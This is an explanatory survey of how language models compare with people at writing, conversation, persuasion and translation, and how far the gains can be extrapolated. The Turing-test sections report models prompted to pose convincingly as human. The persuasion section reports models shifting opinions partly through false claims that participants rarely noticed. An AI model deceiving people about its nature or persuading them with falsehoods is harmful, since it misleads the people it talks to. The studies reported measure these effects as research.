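Much of the sameness comes from post-training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of the same model continue published stories from their openings. One version was from after pretraining and three were from successive stages of post-training. Human authors tend to stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump to another, whereas models move on in more even steps. In continuations of stories from *The New Yorker*, this unevenness was 8% below the human level after pretraining, 15% below after the first stage of post-training and 22% below by the end. Surprise, curiosity and conflict also became less common. The gaps were smaller for amateur stories, mainly because these were already closer to the model's usual style.

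The pretrained model's writing was already flatter than the human authors', so post-training isn't the only cause. The first comparison changes both the training and the prompt, because the pretrained model continued the text without an instruction, while the later versions were told to continue it.

Rewards based on human preferences can narrow a model's range even when the preferences are slight. Suppose a model is equally likely to end a story happily or ambiguously, and raters prefer the happy ending 55% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices scores the happy ending 0.2 higher. When developers penalise drifting away from the earlier model, the ideal result of training is:

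new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the happy ending becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the ambiguous one, and the model writes it 88% of the time. The ambiguous ending then appears in about one story in eight, though nearly half of the raters' choices favoured it. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that raters systematically prefer familiar text, which would push many such choices in the same direction.

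Losing variety isn't always bad, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that on tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. It also finds that how much variety a model loses depends largely on the choice of training data, and that changing how the model generates answers can't fully restore it. Larger models don't solve the problem either. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), the larger post-trained models mostly told less varied stories than the smaller ones.

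A model can win most comparisons with human writers and still leave readers worse off, because its stories are too alike. Suppose a magazine asks 100 people for a story and has a model write a rival to each one. The model writes about a lonely lighthouse keeper every time, and judges prefer its story in 60 of the 100 pairs. If the editor prints the winner of each pair, the magazine will contain 40 different human stories and 60 about lighthouse keepers. Each judge chose correctly but saw only one of the model's stories, and so could not notice the repetition. Li and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI help improved individual stories but made them more alike.

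Fine-tuning on individual authors might reduce this problem, since 30 authors give 30 different styles. But Chakrabarty and colleagues generated only one passage per fine-tuned model, so we can't tell whether a model trained on Robinson would keep using the same images. Human writers can also sound too alike. One writer Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed compared AI's uniform voice to "the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs", the kind of training almost all the human contestants had.

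### Progress in writing

Mirowski and colleagues say that models' creative writing appears to improve with new releases, although readers have tended to find unaided model prose inferior to human writing. Measurements of how quickly it is improving are rarer. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports word-list test scores for 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. On average, a tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 1.5 points, less than a quarter of the standard deviation among people. The gains shrank as models grew, both on this test and when the models wrote film plot summaries.

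These results show how creativity scores vary with model size, not how writing has improved from year to year. A larger distance between words also doesn't make a summary better. Still, the results suggest that enlarging models won't improve writing as quickly as reinforcement learning improved mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

Fine-tuning may also improve how well models write. In the imitation contest, experts chose passages from three prompted models 27% of the time and passages from fine-tuned GPT-4o 58% of the time. That gain required neither a larger model nor more pretraining. A chatbot's default prose may therefore be a poor measure of how well the underlying model can write.

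## Are models better than people at conversation and persuasion?

In text conversations, models shift people's opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers do, mainly because they write much more in the same time. They can also pass for human in short chats when given suitable instructions. There is much less evidence about whether they are better at conversation in general, which includes taking hints, clearing up misunderstandings and remembering what someone said last week.

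### The Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The interrogator chatted with the person and the machine side by side for up to five minutes.

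Jones and Bergen told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also told some models to act as a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine as the human, in per cent.

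| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

When the models used the persona, interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 over the actual human significantly more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. For LLaMa-3.1, this was true only in the Prolific group.

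### Why seeming human is a separate skill

The 73% doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was better at conversation than the people it beat. Interrogators chose whichever witness came closer to their idea of a person, or further from their idea of a chatbot. Some picked ELIZA because it was unpleasant, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Interrogators who chose a witness for not knowing something tended to be right. A witness could therefore lose by being polite and well informed, qualities most people would want in a conversation partner.

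This helps explain why the persona mattered so much. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and thorough, and the persona replaced those habits with casual ones. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, but gave the human witnesses no such coaching. They suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

A persona can also lower expectations. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and its promoters claimed that it had passed the Turing test. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the persona made judges more tolerant of the chatbot's poor conversation. This objection applies less to GPT-4.5, which had to keep up its role while the interrogator compared it directly with a real person. But GPT-4.5 had to be told how to seem human.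 When Jones and Bergen told it only that it was in a Turing test, interrogators usually identified it as the machine.

### Longer games and better judges

Five minutes for two conversations gives interrogators little time to probe, and the median game had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a 15-minute version on Prolific, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa-3.1 allows the best comparison between the two versions because it had the same persona and the same kind of interrogator in both. Its rate fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could be due to chance.

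Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got a very different result. Their interrogators, from a university in New Zealand, correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, which lasted about 14 minutes on average. Turing's standard was whether a machine would fool the interrogator as often as a man pretending to be a woman does, so they ran that game too, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games.

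The missing time limit probably wasn't the main reason GPT-4-Turbo failed. It is an older model, and its prompt asked for formal language in answers of up to two sentences. GPT-4o, a newer model, also did badly in five-minute games when it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between a game's length and the interrogator's accuracy, but interrogators gave only one wrong verdict in the games involving a computer, so the study had little chance of detecting a link. More material doesn't always help judges. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people trying to tell real group discussions from model-written ones did not do significantly better with longer discussions, and at 16 posts their accuracy was close to chance.

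Neither of these Turing tests used expert judges. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from computer science and philosophy because Turing said judges should not be experts on machines. In Jones and Bergen's test, knowing about language models or frequently using chatbots made no consistent difference to interrogators' accuracy.

People who know the person being imitated have a different kind of expertise. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and asked 20 of his friends and colleagues to tell it from him in chats of up to ten minutes. Thirteen chose correctly. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so the friends may have been guessing or may be quite good at this. The game also gave players a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to keep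 them from asking about shared memories, which a suspicious friend would ask about first in real life. In another study that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular person, and models did far worse with these judges than with strangers.

Better judges may well tell models from people where ordinary judges fail, because the text still contains clues. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by GPT-5. A simple statistical program could tell which was which with 92.5% accuracy from features such as punctuation, typing errors and redundancy. People noticed much less, scoring 0.77 when looking for the AI's answer and 0.27 when looking for the human one, on a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing.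 As a judge, GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks. The study used single answers, whereas an interrogator in a live chat can ask follow-up questions. Still, a model whose language is measurably different from people's can pass a Turing test because people overlook the differences.

### Contests with debaters and canvassers

Persuasion is easier to measure than conversation, because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a discussion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports about 16,000 conversations measured this way. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated, and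 the researchers measured each persuader's effect relative to that group.

The models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points on average. The table gives the results for people, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people from Prolific | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
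| 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were. The best could also win prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour, and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

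Few studies of language compare models with people this skilled. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two of their four experiments. The most persuasive person, a debater, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the models in those experiments. The researchers acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust.

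In the last experiment, 18 canvassers from the same firm and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had collected donations for seven years. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is more reliable than the headline claim that the model was over three times as effective, because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. Canvassers normally talk to people in speech, so the typed format probably suited them less than it suited the model.

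Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The models still led the human persuaders by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

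### Speed, quantity and accuracy

The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and took about 95 seconds to reply. The models wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word message would take more than eight minutes.

To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran an experiment in which models had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. In the same experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that beat them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place. The coaching raised their effect by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance, and they still trailed the unrestricted models by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7). But they tied with the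 restricted models, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

If speed counts separately from quality, these results are best described as a tie between the models and some of the world's best debaters, with both having about twice the effect of ordinary people. The experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of length, because the restricted models were both slower and briefer. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. In practice, a campaigner can paste in prepared arguments, which might close part of the gap with the unrestricted models without any AI.

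The extra length probably helped because it held more information. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasive effect between models and people. This evidence is mostly correlational and doesn't explain why more claims work better. Readers might add up the arguments, find one that suits them, or take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

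Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People hardly noticed inaccuracy, and the number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether the other person felt lied to. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues did not run a version in which people and models were equally accurate, so nobody knows how much of the models' lead would remain without the false claims. Few would call changing someone's mind with false statements a better use of language.

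Ratings of the restricted models also provide direct evidence that seeming human differs from being good to talk to. Participants rated these models 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted ones on a 100-point scale, but 6.4 points less enjoyable, and felt less well understood by them. In the fundraising experiment, participants found the model more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. These ratings are the closest either body of research comes to measuring conversational quality, although people who have just been persuaded may rate their partner generously on everything.

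### Hints, irony and tact

Facts and arguments help in a 14-minute conversation about policy, but much everyday conversation depends on what people leave unsaid. Comparisons between models and people on this skill have had mixed results. In Morosi and colleagues' experiment on "if" sentences, models did worse than people, often because the models applied strict logic.

Irony seems to be easier for models. In 2024, a team led by the psychologist James Strachan compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on tests of social understanding. GPT-4 interpreted ironic remarks better than people did and handled hints at least as well, but it did worse on stories about a faux pas. In a typical story, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, not realising that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful but gave no definite answer on whether the visitor knew the curtains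 were new, because the story didn't state it. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered well.

GPT-4 therefore seemed able to make the inference but unlikely to commit to it. The same tendency may explain the results on "if" sentences. In conversation, failing to act on a hint can be as frustrating to the speaker as missing it. The stories that Zhao and colleagues used with GPT-5 also involved irony and misunderstanding, but their judges only had to say who had written each answer, not whether it was right.

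### Long and spoken conversations

The 15-minute Turing test is the best recent comparison of people with reasonably new models in longer conversations, but its conversations were still short, with a median of 22 messages. Even if every message had reached the 300-character limit, the median conversation would have been little more than 1,000 words, which a current model can reread in full before each reply. Friends and colleagues, by contrast, refer back to things they said months ago and know which of those things no longer matter. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or several hours, which would partly address this.

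The format also removes much of what makes conversation difficult. In most of these experiments, each side had to wait for the other's reply. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, point out that people normally send several messages in a row, interrupt themselves and add to earlier thoughts. Their experiment put people and models in group chats, and participants still sometimes took models for people. But it involved only 17 people in three-minute chats.

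Strict turn-taking also makes it harder to repair a misunderstanding. In ordinary talk, a listener can interrupt to ask "Which Sarah?" before the speaker continues. Neither the Turing tests nor the persuasion experiments measured how often models or people noticed misunderstandings, or how quickly they corrected them.

Timing matters even more in speech. People usually start to answer about a fifth of a second after the other person stops, so they plan their reply while still listening and judge from the grammar and intonation when the turn will end. A model that reasons for ten seconds may produce a better answer, but the other person will notice the silence and may take it as reluctance.

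Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, but their results suggest that the models' lead would be smaller in spoken conversation. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say, and few listeners would sit through several of those. People would also reply faster, because the debaters' 54 words would take about 20 seconds to say instead of a minute and a half to compose and type. Voice might also help people by conveying warmth or status, although the researchers cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

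## Can the gains so far be extrapolated?

Past gains are good evidence that language models will keep improving for the next few years, but weak evidence about when they will overtake a particular group of people at a particular task. Predicting the date requires knowing the shape of the curve of progress, and several curves usually fit the same results. For some tasks, such as writing a novel, nobody has measured progress well enough to draw a curve.

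### The argument and its premises

The case for extrapolation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models have become better at language with each generation since GPT-4.
2. Several independent methods produced the gains, so progress can continue even if one of them stops working.
3. Nothing in training marks human level as a stopping point.
4. Models will therefore probably overtake people at the language tasks where people still lead.

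The first premise is well supported for general capability, which has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and reasonably well supported for translation. The evidence is weaker for prose and conversation, because few researchers have given the same test to successive generations of models.

The second premise depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose larger pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning each have a 30% chance of stalling in the next two years. If the three chances are independent, the probability that all three stall is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But all three need more computing power every year, so a shortage of chips or money would slow them together, and the probability could be much closer to 30%. If the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is a fair guide, conversation and style may also depend mainly on pretraining, and progress in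 the other two methods would then do less to keep those skills improving.

The third premise is true of pretraining, which rewards models for predicting text far better than people can. It is only partly true of training on human preferences, which stops helping once the judges can no longer tell which of two answers is better.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if progress doesn't level off below the human score. For example, a model's score that closes half the remaining distance to 80 every year will keep rising but never reach a human score of 81.

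### Scores that flatten near 100

On many language benchmarks, models' scores rose quickly for a few years and then more slowly. This slowdown doesn't necessarily mean the method is reaching its limit, because gains must shrink as scores approach 100%, even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

Statisticians deal with this by converting a percentage into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

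log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 89% is about equal to a rise from 90% to 95% on the log-odds scale, although one is nine points and the other five. The first takes the log-odds from 1.39 to 2.09, a gain of 0.70, and the second takes them from 2.20 to 2.94, a gain of 0.75. The two rises also remove similar shares of the model's errors, 45% and 50%.

The next table follows an imaginary model that starts at 50% and gains 0.7 in log-odds every year.

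| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 0.7 | 67% | 17 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 80% | 13 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 89% | 9 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 94% | 5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 97% | 3 |

Progress here is steady by construction, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that it was ending. The capability index relies on the same relationship between ability and scores.

Converting scores to log-odds doesn't correct for errors in the test. If the key to a 100-question test has eight wrong answers, a model that understands everything will score 92, and its log-odds will stop at 2.44. A flat line near the top is therefore compatible with steady progress, a bad key or a real limit, and only a harder test can distinguish between them.

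The same arithmetic gives less reason for optimism about reliability. Cutting serious errors from one article in 100 to one in 1,000 raises the share of articles without such errors from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of 2.3 in log-odds. That is as large as the gain from 50% to 91%, and it would take the imaginary model more than three years. A system could surpass professionals in average quality well before it became as reliable as an editor needs.

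### Abilities that appear suddenly

Extrapolation also assumes that progress is gradual. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) challenged this assumption. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps were a "mirage" created by the choice of measure. An all-or-nothing score can jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. For example, a 300-page novel might count as a success only if no page contradicts an earlier one. If the pages are independent, the chance of success is the chance for a single page raised to the 300th power.

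| Chance that a page is free of contradictions | Chance that the whole novel is |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 74% |

A critic who judged only whole novels would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden breakthrough, which they would have expected if they had counted contradictions per page.

Some jumps in ability seem to remain when researchers use a different measure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers, or stages of calculation. A model with one layer too few fails however its answers are scored. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smoother measures remove some of the jumps but not all. For instance, when researchers train the same model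 repeatedly from different random starting points, the results can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

The dispute weakens confident forecasts in both directions. If some abilities arrive suddenly, a model's failure to take hints is weak evidence that its successor will fail too. Wei, Tay and colleagues asked whether further scaling would bring further abilities. But forecasters can't predict when an ability might appear if they don't know the model size it requires, so the possibility can't replace a measured trend. Wei, Tay and colleagues also define these abilities by model size, while much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

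### Running out of human text

Pretraining needs more text as models grow, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training sets with the total stock of public human text. If trends continued, they expected developers to be training on roughly the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The date would come slightly earlier if developers overtrained their models, which means training a small model on more text than is efficient in order to get a model that is cheaper to run.

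The first year of that range has arrived. Outsiders can't tell how close the leading developers are to running out of text, because most no longer describe their training data. OpenAI's published pretraining losses fell faster after February 2026 than in the preceding years, so a shortage of text has not stopped progress on that measure. However, OpenAI measured those losses on computer code, not prose.

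Running out of training text might also matter less than it seems. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a developer that already had the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 could lower its loss by only about 0.03 with an unlimited amount of similar text. This estimate applies the formula well beyond the model sizes and amounts of text it was fitted to, so it is rough at best.

Villalobos and colleagues suggest three ways progress could continue: training on synthetic data (text written by models), transferring what models learn from fields where data are plentiful, and using methods that learn more from each word. Children are evidence that the last is possible, since they learn a language from far fewer words than models do, although they also learn by seeing, hearing and acting.

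Synthetic data help only if a person or program can remove the bad examples. Suppose a model translates 80 of 100 sentences correctly, and a checker keeps all the correct ones and removes 90% of the wrong ones. Of the 82 sentences left, 80 are correct, so the new training data are 98% accurate, compared with 80% for the model's unfiltered output. If the checker has the same weaknesses as the model and catches only half of the mistakes, the figure drops to 89%. Good checkers are easier to build for code than for prose, and a checker that judges each text separately would not make model-written stories less alike.

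Text is already scarce for languages such as Maasai, so progress in them depends on transfer from larger languages. The evidence that this transfer works comes mostly from automatic scores.

### Progress without an answer key

Progress since 2024 has been fastest in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, so a trend line that combines them with language may overstate future gains in language. Reasoning models, for example, did no better than other models at interpreting "if" sentences.

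A possible reply is that developers can train a judge to do the checking. Translated, a company in Rome that sells human and machine translation, used this approach for its latest system, Lara 3. According to the company's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026), earlier versions learned by reproducing a professional translation of each sentence. In the last phase of training, Lara 3 instead generates several translations of its own, varying the terms, phrasing and style. An automatic judge, built from records of how professional reviewers correct translations, evaluates each one. The training then reinforces the choices that the judge approved, and the cycle repeats millions of times.

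Translated tested Lara 3 by showing professional translators unlabeled output from five systems. A translation passed if at least two of three reviewers considered it good enough for professional use. TuttoTech's *Translated rilascia Lara 3, l’IA che batte ChatGPT e Claude* (2026) gives the results for 16,800 translations from English into 21 languages. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* describes a smaller test of the first Lara, which used the same pass rule and covered nine languages.

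| System | Test of the first Lara | Test of Lara 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lara | 65% | 82% |
| OpenAI's model | 54–58% (GPT-4o) | 69% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | 67% |
| DeepL | 54–58% | 57% |
| Google Translate | 54–58% | 53% |

The tests used different sentences and languages, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But DeepL and Google Translate scored about the same in both, which suggests the second test was no easier. If so, Lara and OpenAI's models both improved considerably at a task that has no answer key.

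Lara 3's lead is less certain than the general improvement. Its judge learned from the company's own professional reviewers, and the company chose the evaluators from its own network of translators, so the test probably favored the preferences Lara 3 was trained to satisfy. The test included no human translations. Reviewers would reject some of those too, so a professional might score above or below 82%.

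Translation is also a good case for training a model as a judge, because the company Translated has 25 million real translations in which professionals marked errors, suggested corrections and gave reasons when they disagreed. There is no known comparable archive for short stories. A judge model trained on the choices of trained writers might work, since they agree with one another far more than general readers do, but their time is expensive and developers may not want to sell writing that suits their taste.

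### What developers have reason to improve

Trends in technology continue partly because someone pays for them. Companies can charge a lot for a model that writes software, and coding models also help developers build the next model. Improving a model's prose earns less and helps less with development. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 despite its strengths in conversation and writing, though its high running costs may have mattered as much as its weak coding.

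Smaller groups can also improve a model's language. Chakrabarty and colleagues spent only about $81 fine-tuning GPT-4o to imitate an author, and specialist firms such as Translated have good reason to spend more. A lack of interest at the largest laboratories would therefore be more likely to delay progress in language than to prevent it.

Commercial demand for further improvement may still run out before models match the best people. Translated advises buyers that quality rarely decides the choice any more, since "leading systems have broadly reached that threshold", and suggests they compare cost, support and consistency across departments. If most customers are satisfied with competent translation, few will pay more for great translation. The same could happen with marketing copy and customer service, leaving demand for better writing to literary prose, which has a small market and little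 money behind it.

### How the experts' forecasts turned out

Forecasts from ten years ago are a check on how well experts can anticipate progress in language. In mid-2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences answered a survey run by the research group AI Impacts and its partners. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) combined their answers into a date by which each AI achievement in the survey had an even chance of being feasible. At least 24 respondents considered each achievement.

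| Task | Even chance by | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 | About right for ordinary professional work; unproven against the best translators |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 | Reached, probably two or three years early |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 | Still open |

The translation forecast is hard to score because the survey is unclear about whom machines had to match. A chart in the 2017 paper describes all the milestones as matching experts or professionals, but later editions label this one "vs. fluent amateur". If the standard was amateurs, the forecast was probably too cautious, because by 2024 machines were already beating professional agencies in some languages. The relevant date for a professional standard is roughly 2024, when machines began to overtake professionals.

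The best evidence about essays is indirect, because it comes from fiction and memoir. In those genres, general readers slightly preferred the prose of prompted models from 2024 to that of trained writers, who write much better than a teenager does in a history essay.

The researchers gave each milestone an even chance of arriving by the stated year, so one task arriving early or late can't prove them wrong. If they judged the dates well, about half of all their milestones should arrive on time. Only two results are in, and they show at most that these experts were not too optimistic when they extrapolated progress in language from 2016.

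Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They compared 18 tasks from 2016, and respondents now gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for 3. Some of this shift may come from the method, because the researchers fit each person's answers to a curve that begins on the day of the survey. Even a task that models can already do therefore receives a future date, as writing a good history essay did in October 2023.

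The forecast for the bestseller moved the other way, from 2049 to the early 2030s, as the 2023 respondents expected it within about ten years. ChatGPT had appeared between the last two surveys. In that single year, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving only from 2061 to 2060 in the previous six years. The experts were evidently revising their forecasts in response to what they had just seen, which is sensible but means that the forecasts add little evidence beyond the trend itself.

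The answers also depend on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at everything, the combined answer was 17 years away. When it asked for the probability of this by certain years, the combined answer put the even chance 34 years away. Individual researchers differ even more. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), nine panelists predicted when machines would reach human-level translation. Their median answer was ten years, or 2029, but the range was one year to 200. Only one panelist considered the bestseller, and put it 70 years away.

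Most current forecasts cover AI as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey on when AI might outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, in 2047. Only some of those occupations are language work, and the date depends on the hardest occupation, so AI could reach that level in translation or editing decades earlier without contradicting either forecast.

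### Time to edit

A forecast by the company Translated, which covers only translation, shows how much a predicted date can depend on the choice of curve. The company's professional translators mostly correct machine drafts. *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines time to edit as the time a translator spends checking and correcting a passage, divided by the number of words in it. The company analysed more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. It predicted when correcting a machine's work would take no longer than checking a colleague's, about one second per word, and called that point "singularity".

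According to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), the average was about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds when the article appeared in January 2023. Futurism dates the lower figure to 2022. A straight line through 3.5 in 2015 and 2 in 2022 falls by 1.5/7, or about 0.214 seconds a year:

time to edit = 3.5 − 0.214 × (years since 2015)

This extrapolation reaches one second after 11.7 years, around the start of 2027. If the 2-second figure is dated to 2023, it reaches one second in 2028. The published forecasts were less precise. TNW reported about five years, MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* about six, and Futurism seven.

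The line must bend before it reaches zero in about 2031, because checking a translation always takes some time. It could bend before reaching one second. All the curves below pass through the same two points, and the last three fall ever more slowly towards a minimum.

| Curve | Seconds per word in 2026 | Reaches one second |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.14 | About 2027 |
| The same percentage fall every year (7.7%) | 1.45 | About 2031 |
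| Slowing towards 0.8 seconds | 1.56 | About 2038 |
| Slowing towards 1.0 seconds | 1.59 | Never, but within 0.1 seconds by about 2040 |
| Slowing towards 1.2 seconds | 1.64 | Never |

Translated calls its yearly data "surprisingly linear", which favours the first row. But halfway between the two points, the straight line and the constant-percentage curve differ by only about 0.1 seconds, so data that look linear could fit either.

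The company explains the line by saying that each further step in quality needs exponentially more resources, and that resources have grown exponentially too. It cites computing power doubling every two years, 6.2% more translated words each year, and a 44-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2019. *The path to signularity is not linear*, from another language company, Logrus Global, starts from the same growing need for resources but predicts a slowdown. When Logrus fine-tuned two translation models, the larger scored 0.60 on an automatic measure and the smaller 0.49, though the larger had about 600 times as many parameters. The two companies disagree mainly about whether resources can keep growing fast enough. Logrus's evidence is only one pair of models, and automatic scores are a poor guide to quality.

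Translated's data selection is another reason to expect the curve to bend. It left out sentences that translators didn't change, because these carry no information about editing. As machines improve, more sentences are left out, and the average increasingly reflects the difficult ones that remain. But the one-second target is the time it takes to check a colleague's sentence that needs no changes. A translator who changes a sentence has to read it as well as correct it, so the average over changed sentences should stay above the target even if the machine is excellent. Taken literally, the measure could therefore fail to show that machines had caught up with human translators.

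The figures also come from favourable conditions. They cover six languages with plenty of text, including English, French and German. The translators worked with Google's systems at first and later mostly with ModernMT, Translated's own system. ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters* says the progress depends heavily on that system and on how the company works. It also gives a more cautious forecast, that the crossing "MAY be possible" within the decade. Marco Trombetti, the company's chief executive, told TNW that the crossing might never happen for some rare languages and subjects.

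Translated sells both human and machine translation, so it has a commercial interest in predicting that singularity is close and won't put customers off human translators. In announcing the finding, Translated (2022) predicted that singularity would increase demand for professional translation tenfold and for machine translation at least a hundredfold. But nobody else has published comparable data, so the company's interest is more a reason to want an independent check than to dismiss the numbers.

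Translated predicted an earlier date using a different measure, errors per thousand words, on chats, reviews and product descriptions that professionals translate without machine help. In *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024), the company said that Lara already made fewer errors than the company's median translator. It expected the next version to reach singularity in 2025, and it defines singularity by comparison with top professionals.

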